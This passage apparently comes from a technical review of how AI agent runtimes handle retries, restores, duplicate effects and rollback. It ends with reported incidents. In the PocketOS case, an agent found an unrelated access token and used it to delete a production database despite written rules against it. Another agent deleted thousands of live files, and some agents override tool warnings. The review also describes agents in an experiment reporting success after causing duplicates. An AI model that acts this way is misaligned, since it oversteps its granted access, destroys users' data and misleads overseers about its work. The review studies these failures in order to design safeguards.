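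Li chose this distribution, so the 84% is not a forecast for any real service. The result still supports asking services to document how long a request can stay in flight. If the documented limit is two minutes and the network does not deliver requests twice, a runtime can work without keys.

### Reports of success

The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes in the main experiment that contained a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

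Often the agent had no evidence of the duplicate. After a double delivery, it had seen only a success message, and a late commit could take effect after the agent's last check, as the LinkedIn post did. Other reports were careless. For example, GPT-5.4 mini received a server error for an email that had gone out, sent it again without checking, and reported success. In the LinkedIn case, a more careful report would have mentioned the timeout and the second attempt. A runtime can supply both facts from its log, where a call with no recorded result followed by a second call is easy to find. The log therefore seems a better starting point for an audit than the agent's own summary.

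### Smaller studies of the same problem

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a wrapper that checks for an effect before it retries. In tests with one model and frequent faults, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. These gains are large partly because the unprotected agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li rebuilt the wrapper in LIMBO, where the models were free to check for themselves, and it made almost no difference on average.

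In a further comparison by Mansoor and colleagues, a version that checked but never retried had a duplicate rate of 20%, against 28% for the full wrapper, and completed 80% of tasks, against 72%. Each retry can run into a new fault. But with 25 runs for each method in the main tests, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested a runtime that keeps a local journal of its calls but cannot query the service, so it is a fairly direct test of logging by itself. In twelve business workflows, replies got lost after the service had made the change.

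| Method | Runs with duplicates |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic retry | 53.3% |
| Automatic retry with idempotency keys, which three of the twelve workflows' services recognised | 45.4% |
| Local journal | 51.7% |

The journal helped very little, as expected from Andreakis's proof that no record on the runtime's side can replace a key. In a later test with two commercial models, Sah and colleagues made the services in all twelve workflows recognise keys. Successful recoveries rose from 33% to 97% of the runs that the agent could complete without a fault, and the duplicates disappeared.

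In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 models a server error that left it unclear whether a write had taken effect. The weaker models failed 34% of the tasks they had previously passed. Some of those failures may come from agents wrongly assuming that a write had succeeded and never resending it.

Li also summarises two studies from about the same time. In Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. Sanjana Gopnal Swamy's IdempotencyBench (2026), which used scripted agents instead of real models, found that keys protect only if they stay the same across retries.

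### One key per intended action

Li's results with real models agree. When every write in LIMBO accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of episodes, and the duplicate rate across the faults fell from 28% to 4%. In the late-commit episodes, agents retried a request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from two retries in which the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

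A model can also pick the wrong key when it has the right one in front of it. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, told models that a request had timed out, gave them its key and explained that resending with that key was safe. Some prompts also contained a second key that had nothing to do with the request. When the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions, chose the wrong one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the prompt called it an "alternative key string", Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly. A protection that depends on a label in the prompt is fragile, and the runtime can avoid the risk by managing the keys itself:

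1. When the runtime accepts a proposed action, it creates a key and logs it with the exact request.
2. Once that entry is on stable storage, the runtime sends the request with the key.
3. After a timeout or a restart, it takes the request and the key from the log and sends both again, ignoring any new key from the model.
4. When the service acknowledges the request, the runtime logs the result.

Automatic retries did a lot of harm without keys, but they are the right behaviour in step 3. They also mean that the runtime doesn't have to determine whether a second call from the model is a retry or a new action. If an agent hands part of its work to another agent, Amazon Web Services advises passing on the key, or one derived from it, so that the protection extends to the second agent's work.

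Creating a key for each log entry and storing it avoids two errors that can occur when the key is calculated from the request. The wrapper built by Mansoor and colleagues calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time slot. If a runtime restarted and recalculated the key in a later slot, the service would treat the retry as a new request. Sah and colleagues leave out the time, so their keys stay the same after a restart, but two identical calls in one task get the same key. If a user asked for two identical 50-euro gift cards, the service would issue only one.

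Some writes are safe without a key because the service accepts them only from a particular starting state. In Xu's tests with lost and delayed replies, three simpler runtimes repeated every alert and every ticket update, but never a change in a case's status, because the service first checked that the old status still applied. The full runtime repeated nothing. When Xu removed its action log, the keys still prevented duplicates, but the runtime recovered from only 200 of 300 faults, compared with all 300 with the log.

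Neither attaching a key to each call nor checking the state before retrying is enough if a single call makes several changes and stops partway. Sah and colleagues interrupted four such workflows in the middle of a change, and agents that used keys recovered in none of them. Li's proof that keys are sufficient assumes that an interrupted batch resumes where it stopped, which these services did not do. Agents that checked the state first recovered in 26% of the runs. All of these recoveries were in one workflow, where the agent could see that a new version of a service was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. In another workflow, a crash had left a lock file that blocked every further attempt, and the agents had no procedure for removing it.

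## Restart and replay when the model can answer differently

An idempotency key protects a retry only if the runtime sends the same request with the same key. After a crash, the runtime can do this if it has the model's answer in its log. If it lost the answer or restored a checkpoint taken before the answer, it has to call the model again, and the model may return a different action.

### Why the same prompt can produce a different answer

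The software that runs a model normally samples each token, which means drawing it at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents at a temperature of 1.0 because that is the default for most providers.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove chance, even though the software then always takes the most likely token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents in which success rates varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at higher settings. Some current models may not accept a temperature setting, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026).

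Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traced most of the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

A model server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its GPU routines group additions differently for different batch sizes. The probabilities for a prompt therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

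Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

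In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that a default routine on Nvidia's H100 chip gave different outputs even for a request running alone, so batching is not the only cause. When they changed only how a request was batched, the model wrote a different tool call for 2 of 188 queries, or about 1%. If a task had 50 calls and each independently had that chance of changing, about 40% of such tasks would contain at least one changed call, although many of the changes might be harmless.

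The model's answer can also change if the provider updates the model or changes how it serves it without telling anyone, as *Beyond Memorization* (2026) points out. A restarted agent may also send a different prompt, because the prompt now contains a later time, an error message or a fresh search result.

### What reproducible output would fix

Models can produce reproducible output, but more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary routines and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

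Making one request reproducible can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of eleven requests that all had to use the slower routines because one needed reproducible output, and throughput fell by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates text the fast way, then checks it and redoes any part that differs from the reproducible result.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept most of the fast routines but gave them batches of a fixed shape, padding any empty places. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant routines. Qi and colleagues fix only the arrangement used for a protected request, so the other requests in the batch can change.

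These guarantees apply only to one fixed installation. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the hardware, routine version or number format. An agent that waits a week for a manager's approval may resume on different chips, and an agent that uses a commercial model usually can't control which chips the model runs on.

Within those limits, reproducible output would make replay exact. A runtime that had lost an answer could send the same prompt and get the same answer, including the same payment identifier. It would also get the same decision, even if that decision no longer made sense. Suppose an agent decides to book a flight because it costs 900 euros, and the price rises to 1,100 while the runtime is down. If the runtime sends the old prompt, the model chooses the flight again. The runtime could put the new price in the prompt, but then the same answer is no longer guaranteed, because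 the prompt is different.

The runtime can reproduce the answer just as exactly by saving it when it first arrives. This takes a little storage and needs no cooperation from the provider. The runtime still has to check before commit whether the old decision is valid.

### Reusing the answer or asking again

Reusing a recorded answer keeps the agent on its earlier path and avoids a second model call. Calling the model again lets the agent respond to what has changed, as in LogAct's recovery, where the model reads the log and proposes how to continue. But a new proposal may repeat or contradict an effect that has already happened.

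If the earlier request could not have left the runtime, the runtime can discard the old answer and call the model again with current information. Otherwise, the runtime should first determine what happened to the request, then give the model the result and ask for the next step.

Resending the recorded request to find out whether it went through is risky, even with an idempotency key. If the first request never arrived and the user has since cancelled the order, the service will now make a payment for the cancelled order. A service could avoid this by letting the runtime cancel a request by its key, so that any copy arriving later would have no effect.

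### How Temporal, Restate and DBOS record model calls

Durable execution rebuilds a program's state by running the program again. Temporal (2025), which makes a durable-execution engine, says that only part of the program has to behave predictably. It was answering some developers' view that agents are too unpredictable for durable execution. The agent's loop goes in "workflow" code, which must take the same path whenever it receives the same results. Model calls and tool calls go in separate functions called Activities, which may return something different each time. Temporal's tutorial therefore bars model calls from workflow code.

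Temporal saves the result of each finished Activity in an event history. After a crash, recovery works as follows.

1. A worker process fetches the history and runs the workflow code from the start with its original input.
2. When the code reaches the first model call, Temporal returns the recorded answer without contacting the model.
3. The code therefore chooses the same tool as before, and Temporal returns that tool's recorded result.
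4. When the history runs out, Temporal starts making real calls again.

Restate records model calls, tool results and incoming signals in a journal. For one popular agent toolkit, it provides a model wrapper that saves every response on the Restate server and returns the saved response during recovery. The developer wraps each tool's work in a separate function that saves the result.

DBOS has developers mark an agent's entry point as a durable workflow and each tool call as a step. It stores the inputs and outputs of finished steps in database tables. It does the same for a model call if the call runs as a step.

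The timing of a crash determines what each engine can recover. For example, an engine might record a model's answer containing a payment request before starting the payment.

| Time of the crash | What the engine does on restart | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the model answers, before the engine records the answer | Calls the model again | The answer may differ, and the user pays for two calls |
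| After the engine records the answer, before it sends the payment | Reuses the answer and sends the payment | The decision may be out of date |
| After the payment company acts, before the engine records the result | Sends the recorded payment request again | A second payment, unless the company recognises the key |
| After the engine records the result | Reuses both the answer and the result | Nothing happens twice |

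Losing an unrecorded answer is usually harmless because nothing has acted on it. An exception is an answer streamed to the user's screen, because the user may have read a promise that the restarted agent never makes.

The protection also depends on where the developer draws the boundaries between steps. If one step contains both the model call and the payment, a crash after the payment makes the engine repeat both, and the model may write a different request. Generating a random key inside the payment step causes the same problem, because every retry produces a new key.

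### Finishing a workflow and backing out of one

In *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that durable execution solves only the easier part of the problem. In their experience, the steps of a successful workflow make up about 10% of an application, and the other 90% handles errors and unexpected failures. A durable engine resumes an interrupted workflow, but someone still has to decide what happens when, for example, a customer's card is declined after a shop has reserved the goods.

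When DBOS changes its own database, it writes the data change and the log entry in one transaction, so either both survive a crash or neither does. But when a reply from an outside payment company is missing, Stonebraker and colleagues see little choice but to resend the request and rely on the company to ignore duplicates.

If the company can't do that, they suggest reading the affected values, such as a balance, before and after the request. A balance that changed as expected suggests the request succeeded, an unchanged balance suggests it failed, and any other value leaves the outcome unknown. Li's proof shows that an unchanged balance justifies a retry only if the first request can no longer arrive.

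Stonebraker and colleagues also require any step that can't be undone to come last in its workflow, so a process with several such steps becomes several workflows, each ending with one of them. This suits a shop's checkout, where the programmer knows the steps in advance, but an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs a second irreversible action.

Their standard for backing out a failed workflow is stricter than running compensations. The data should end up as though only the other workflows had run. Suppose one workflow gives everyone in the toy department a raise, another adds an employee to it, and the first then fails. A compensation that lowers the pay of everyone now in the department would wrongly cut the newcomer's pay.

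To meet this standard, the system would restore the data to the point where the failed workflow began and then rerun the other workflows' steps. The prototype does not yet do this, and the method does not cover calls to outside services. Model calls would make replay harder still. If another agent based a decision on the withdrawn data, its recorded answer is no longer justified, and a new call may lead to different actions.

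The prototype supports both compensation and a simpler alternative, which runs the whole workflow as one database transaction that the system can roll back. Stonebraker and colleagues compared the two on a simulated bicycle shop.

| Conditions | Compensation, orders per second | One transaction, orders per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 worker, demand spread evenly | 24.0 | 43.7 |
| 50 workers, demand spread evenly | 319.0 | 397.9 |
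| 50 workers, some models more popular | 196.0 | 43.4 |
| 20 workers, popular models, payment takes 1 second longer | 15.9 | 2.0 |

One long transaction is faster when workflows rarely compete, because the database commits once instead of four times. It is a poor choice when workers need the same bicycles and a step is slow, because the database holds its locks during that step. In the last row, one order in ten took 24.6 seconds or longer, compared with 1.1 seconds for compensation. Model calls often take longer than a second, so that row is the closest match for agents that share popular data.

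### A payment with a new identifier

Restoring a checkpoint, unlike replaying a full history, returns the agent to an earlier state and discards the answers that came after it, including any payment request. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers 500 dollars to a payee called Bob. The model makes up a unique identifier that the bank uses to detect duplicate transfers.

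| Event | What the restored or running agent has | Transfers at the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework saves a checkpoint | Instruction to pay Bob | None |
| The agent sends 500 dollars with identifier A | Instruction and request A | 500 dollars (A) |
| The agent crashes, and the framework restores the checkpoint | Instruction to pay Bob | 500 dollars (A) |
| The model writes the request again, with identifier B | Instruction and request B | 500 dollars (A) and 500 dollars (B) |

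The bank has never received identifier B before, so its duplicate detection correctly accepts the payment. Bob gets 1,000 dollars, and each payment looks normal in the bank's records.

Zheng and colleagues reproduced this with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate, and none of the ten without a restore did. Ten trials with one model can't establish a rate for agents in general, but the contrast is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates. The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none enforces exactly-once behaviour for tool calls. Someone who can trigger a restore could exploit this weakness.

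They attribute the changed request to GPU rounding differences, which can occur even at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, sampling is a simpler explanation. In either case, reproducible output would help only if the prompt after the restore were exactly the same as before.

ACRFence, a proposed defence, would sit between the agent and its tools and keep a log that survives the restore. When the restored agent makes an irreversible call, a small model would compare it with the logged calls. The model would ignore details that normally vary, such as identifiers and times, and focus on those that show the call's purpose, such as the amount and the recipient.

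- If the new call means the same as the old one, ACRFence returns the recorded result and sends nothing.
- If the call is different, ACRFence blocks it and shows the agent the earlier record. The agent can continue only by explicitly declaring a new branch.

Zheng and colleagues did not implement this defence, so there is no evidence of how well it works. The comparison may be difficult because a second 500-dollar transfer to Bob could be a repeat of the first or the next instalment, and the two requests could look identical. A model that guesses wrong would either block a payment that Bob is owed or pay him twice. If the runtime created a key and kept it outside the checkpoint, the model would not have to guess.

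### Five frameworks and one contract

Even a fixed program can repeat an effect if the framework resumes it badly. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested this with ordinary Python tasks in place of a model, so any difference came from the framework. His contract for resuming a run has six requirements:

- Execution continues from the recorded state.
- An effect happens at most once on each branch.
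- If a person answers the same approval request differently on two branches, each branch follows its own answer.
- The framework rejects invalid data instead of saving it.
- Each approval counts once.
- Identical logs lead to identical recovery decisions.

Khan wrote the contract in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough for a program to check them. The checker explored every reachable state of a reference design, up to 7.4 million states in the largest version, and found no violation. This shows that the requirements can all be met together. To see whether real frameworks meet them, Khan interrupted and resumed test workflows and counted their effects in a separate ledger.

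| Framework | Behaviour after a crash or restore | Other findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeats completed work after a crash, but not after a pause for approval | Saves invalid data without an error |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeats completed work, although the documentation for its checkpoints promises otherwise | The saved state can look correct after a repeat |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeats earlier work in one pattern, as its documentation warns, but not in another | Keeps different answers on separate branches |
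| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Cannot resume after a crash in the middle of a step | Repeats nothing, because nothing runs |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Repeats no effects after a restore | Rejects altered data with an error |

In the CrewAI test, a completed method ran again, but its counter ended at the number expected from a single run because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its starting values. Only the separate ledger showed the second effect. If the method had charged a card, it would have charged the customer twice, and the workflow's records would still have looked correct.

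Khan killed LangGraph's process at different moments. When the kill came after an effect but before LangGraph had recorded it, the effect was duplicated every time, which no framework can prevent without help from the service. LangGraph also repeated tasks whose results it had already saved, which it could have avoided by using those results. Its main faults appeared whether it saved its state in memory, in an SQLite file or in a PostgreSQL database.

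LangGraph can also act on an outdated approval decision. Khan answered an approval request with "yes", returned to the same checkpoint and answered "no". LangGraph saved the "no" but acted on the "yes". With two Claude models in place of the fixed tasks, the same fault occurred in all 80 runs, and the tool ran again with the first decision.

One approval can also trigger the same action more than once. In tests with SQLite and PostgreSQL, Khan had 2 to 16 processes resume the same waiting workflow within 25 milliseconds of one another. The 400 runs should have produced 400 effects but produced 2,628, with as many as 16 from a single approval. LangGraph does not durably mark an approval as used until the approved step ends, so a slow step leaves more time for duplicates. When the step took two seconds, all four processes in the test ran it even when their arrivals were spread over as much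 as a second.

Khan built an add-on that claims the approval in shared storage before any work begins. It let one process continue and refused the others in all ten runs on each database. These tests show that the faults exist in particular versions from July 2026, but Khan makes no claim about how often they occur in practice.

Khan also proved that no framework can correctly handle a second "yes" for an approval it has already used unless the message shows whether it is an accidental repeat or a request to run the step again on a new branch. An accidental repeat should have no effect, but without that distinction the framework receives the same information in both cases. Choosing at random would still be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The caller therefore has to mark a new branch explicitly, as the second part of ACRFence's rule requires. The first part still relies on a model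 to recognise a repeat.

### When a possible rollback is also valid

A framework may restore a checkpoint perfectly and still leave the agent's work inconsistent. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one subtask reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and a second picks a time and sends the invitations. The runtime then finds that the first subtask used outdated calendars. It can roll back that subtask and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out, and the new list of proposed times may not include the one that was sent.

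Their system, DART, restores part of a task only from a point that passes four tests:

- The runtime can tell exactly which instance of a subtask failed.
- The subtask had reached a complete result that later work could use.
- Restarting there repeats only that subtask.
- The rules for its effects allow a rollback past that point.

DART then checks whether any later subtask has used the result and committed its own work. If so, it reruns the whole task instead of rolling back part of it. Otherwise it restores the latest suitable checkpoint. In the calendar example, the invitations prevent a partial rollback.

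Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks with failures after some work had been committed. In the scheduling case, running everything again took 29 actions and about 35 seconds. DART repeated one action and recovered in 1.1 seconds. Returning to the start of the failed subtask did not work. A version built on LangGraph's checkpoints failed a similar scheduling case that DART completed, but succeeded on the navigation tasks.

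In an audit of 47 recovery attempts, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12. Reviewers found no unsafe rollbacks and no unnecessary blocks, but with only 35 rollbacks, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as about 10%. Before the tests, people had reviewed the possible restore points, the links between subtasks and the rules for effects. An agent that invents subtasks as it works would not have these reviewed in advance. DART responds only to failures that the runtime can observe, so an outdated calendar that nobody notices would not trigger it.

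A complete rerun, which Yang and colleagues call "always safe but wasteful", is safe only if repeating the task does no harm. In the calendar example, a rerun would send a second set of invitations without cancelling the first. The runtime would have to withdraw the first set before starting again, and by then some guests might already have rearranged their day.

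## Evidence from deployed tools and reported incidents

A runtime can withdraw an invitation or safely repeat a payment only if the tool allows it, so the runtime needs information about what each tool allows. In the prototypes, developers supplied this information. A runtime that connects to thousands of tools written by other people has to rely on what those tools declare.

### The four hints of the Model Context Protocol

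The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives tools from any provider a common format. The provider runs an MCP server, and the runtime requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description for the model, the inputs the tool accepts and up to four optional hints, each set to true or false.

| Hint | Meaning if true | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | Whether its answer may be out of date |
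| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite something | Whether anyone can restore it, and until when |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | How long this holds, and how to request the same thing twice on purpose |
| Open-world | The tool deals with systems beyond the server, such as the web | Which systems, and who can see the effect |

The protocol does not enforce the hints. Its definition of "destructive" is also narrower than "irreversible". A tool that only adds things counts as non-destructive, so an email tool can correctly carry that label even though nobody can recall a sent email.

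A yes-or-no hint cannot express most of what a runtime needs. After a timeout, it needs a key to resend or a way to look up the earlier request. Before a commit it may need a hold, and after an abort it needs the name and inputs of a compensating tool. If a payment tool is safe to repeat only when the caller attaches a key, the provider has to explain this in the description or the list of inputs, and each provider can do so differently. Trofimov and Novikov compared the hints with the capabilities that would exclude their eight anomalies and found that the hints don't fully express any of these capabilities. MCP's experimental long-running calls don't supply a compensation either, because cancelling a call does not undo its effects.

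A hint also applies to the whole tool, while the danger may lie in one call's inputs. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command uses a temporary "shadow" database, which it empties first, and the agent gave it the live database's address instead. The command reset all 22 tables, and backups restored only part of the data. Most people would expect a comparison command to be read-only. The account rests on one developer's Reddit post, but the mechanism is plausible.

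### A census of 98,291 tools

Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. It listed 18,688 distinct servers, of which 9,234 had a remote address. They requested a list of tools from each of these 9,234 servers, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. Together, those servers listed 98,291 tools.

One publisher, Pipeworx, accounts for 45% of the tools and sets all four hints on each one. In the table, a hint counts as set whether its value is true or false.

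| Share of tools | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one hint set | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints set | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Read-only, with the destructive hint also set | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| Not read-only, with the destructive hint set | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Without Pipeworx's tools, nearly half of the remaining tools have no hints. The most common combination of hints in the full census (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) falls from 39.9% of tools to 7.3%, so its frequency mostly reflects one publisher's template.

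The destructive hint is the only hint about risk, and it adds no information for a read-only tool. With or without Pipeworx, only about one tool in eight has hints that usefully indicate whether it might destroy something. Some providers do distinguish between their tools, as 76.7% of the servers that offer several tools and set any hints use more than one combination of hints.

The census cannot show whether the hints are accurate, because Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools. A server may detect repeated payments without declaring it, and a runtime that relies on the hints can't then use that protection. Another may declare a tool idempotent when it isn't. The census also leaves out 9,454 servers that users have to install and run themselves, and 4,318 that failed to connect. It counts every tool equally, however often agents call it, so the percentages describe what providers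 publish and not what agents typically encounter.

Research on agents shows a similar gap. *Always-On Agents*, the survey that found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works (6%), calls rollback the rarest capability in the lifecycle of an agent's stored state. Most of the work it covers is about accumulating and retrieving information. The survey presents its collection as a map of the field, not a complete count, and research papers are a poor guide to what commercial products contain. Still, 6% is low enough that rollback would probably remain rare in a moderately different selection of works.

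### A database deleted through an unexpected route

News reports show some of what can happen when these protections are missing, but they cannot be used to estimate how often failures occur. They cover spectacular losses, while a duplicate 40-euro charge is unlikely to make the news, and nobody counts the tasks that went well or the mistakes that someone quietly repaired. The reports are more useful for checking whether a particular safeguard would have been in the right place.

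PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026, according to a first-hand account by its founder, Jer Crane (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It looked for another credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to request that the hosting company, Railway, delete a storage volume that held the live data. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also permitted deletions.

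Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, agrees that customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion request sent directly to the company's programming interface (API) took effect at once.

The two accounts differ on the backups. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the backups had been deleted with the volume and that the newest usable copy was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups appear unavailable, and Railway, which also keeps copies at another site, later recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists "significant data loss", so a count based on such entries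 could include temporary losses.

The agent sent its request from the command line, which determines which safeguards could have caught it.

| Safeguard | Would the request have passed through it? | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime that stages calls to a declared "delete volume" tool | No | Volume deleted |
| Sandbox that blocks network access | Yes | Request blocked |
| Sandbox that permits traffic to Railway | Yes | Request recorded, volume deleted |
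| Limit on the number of deletions | Only if the runtime could interpret the request | Volume deleted, since it counts as one item |
| Token restricted to the test environment | Yes, at Railway | Request refused |
| 48-hour delay in Railway's API | Yes | Deletion reversible for two days |
| Backups the token cannot delete | Not needed | Data recoverable after an outage |

Staging inside the runtime can therefore hold back only the actions that pass through the runtime. A delay at the service covers every deletion, because all deletions go through the service, but someone has to notice before the delay ends. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been long enough. Railway has since applied the delay to deletions made through its API as well.

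The agent also had written instructions against destructive actions, but they did not stop the request. Crane published the explanation that the agent wrote afterwards, which listed the rules it had broken. Such explanations are weak evidence of why a model acted.

### A test copy that led back to the originals

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* adds that the original Reddit post has disappeared.

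According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had tried to stage the work by instructing the agent to make copies, repair and test those, and leave the originals alone. To rebuild the test copy, the agent wrote a script to delete the old one. That copy contained 614 Windows directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project. It deleted 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the old copy.

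A staging runtime such as Cordon would have helped only if its temporary copy of the workspace had no working links to the originals. Otherwise, the script would have deleted live files during the trial run, and comparing the temporary folder before and after would not have revealed the deletions. A safer design also blocks any write whose real destination is outside the copy. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts file access, but Antipov reports that it does not work on Windows without an additional Linux layer.

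A limit on deletions also has to count individual files and apply before any are deleted. A runtime that counts tool calls would have counted the whole script as one call. If the operating system had stopped the script after 10,000 deletions, it would have run for about 19 seconds at its average speed. The old copy held only 7,332 files, so at least 2,668 live files would already have been deleted. If the runtime had staged the deletions and checked them against the limit before carrying any out, no live files would have been lost.

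A remote backup would have helped regardless of the links. The script also reached the folder containing the project's git history, and the developer had no current copy in a remote repository. Git could still list thousands of file names, but their contents were gone. A remote copy protects everything up to the last upload if the agent has no permission to delete or overwrite it.

### A plan with no independent reader

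Alexey Grigorev described another loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud when the agent's command destroyed the systems behind DataTalks.Club, his course platform. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, because of which the software could not distinguish the real systems from duplicates that were safe to delete. Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery snapshots were also deleted, and that Claude had advised against putting both sites on shared infrastructure. Grigorev eventually recovered the database.

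The command belonged to Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform already separates proposing changes from making them. Its "plan" command lists what it would create, change and destroy, and "apply" makes those changes. A reader's comment under *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) quotes Grigorev as writing that he let the agent run both commands and did not review the plan himself.

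In this incident, the destructive call went through an ordinary, recognisable command. A runtime could have let the agent run Terraform's "plan" freely, held back "apply", and required a person's approval for any plan that destroys a database. Terraform can also save a plan and apply exactly that version, which prevents the actions from changing between approval and commit. The snapshots failed as a backup because the same command could delete them.

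A confirmation step gives little protection if the agent can complete it. Prisma, the company behind the database tool in the July incident, writes that agents often ignore the tool's warnings. When a warning stopped an unattended command, the error message listed the options for overriding the warning. Prisma describes a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 tables deleted because the settings pointed to the production database. Crane argues for confirmations that an agent can't supply, such as approval through a separate channel.

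None of these losses involved a crash, a timeout or a repeated request. The services and programs carried out the agent's commands as given, so idempotency keys and recovery logs would not have prevented any of them. These incidents are not evidence that failures of those three kinds are rare, because duplicates attract less attention and LIMBO's agents usually reported success after causing one.

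### What agents would need from outside services

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes that runtimes record each task's footprint, meaning everything it reads and writes in the agent's own files, the runtime and outside systems. In the paper's main example, one agent removes an outdated feature from Django, a web framework. A second agent then updates code that still reads a value the first agent deleted. The agents run in the right order, but the plan does not record that the second task depends on that value, so the error appears only in the final tests.

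Tests of this task used two Claude models and averaged the results over five runs. Running subtasks in parallel, with only their planned order enforced, took about 40% less time than running them one by one, but it introduced errors. A planner then examined the failed plan and added the missing dependencies. The repaired plan succeeded with both models and was still 1.23 times as fast as running everything in sequence. This is evidence for tracking reads and writes, at least in code.

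A runtime can control an outside service's effects in the same way only if the service supports this. Mraz and colleagues ask for five features but have not built or tested them. Several services already offer something similar.

| Requested feature | Similar features in use | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept a task's transaction identifier, pass it on to other services, and reverse everything done under it | Idempotency keys | A key covers one request and does not reverse it |
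| Keep changes provisional until confirmed, or offer a compensation | Card authorisation holds; Railway's delayed deletions | Many services act at once |
| Accept a change only if the data the task read is still current | Conditional writes in databases such as Amazon's DynamoDB | The condition usually covers data in one service only |
| Declare whether an operation is read-only, idempotent or reversible, and name its inverse | MCP hints | No hint for reversibility and no named inverse |
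| Provide cheap branches, so that each agent can work on a private copy | Git branches; database branches from services such as Neon | A way to merge the results safely |

In a card authorisation, a shop asks the customer's bank to reserve an amount. The shop later collects the money or releases it, and the reservation lapses if the shop does neither. This is close to a prepare step, but it reserves only money. On the 1,500-euro trip, a 900-euro authorisation would not stop the airline from selling the seat to someone else.

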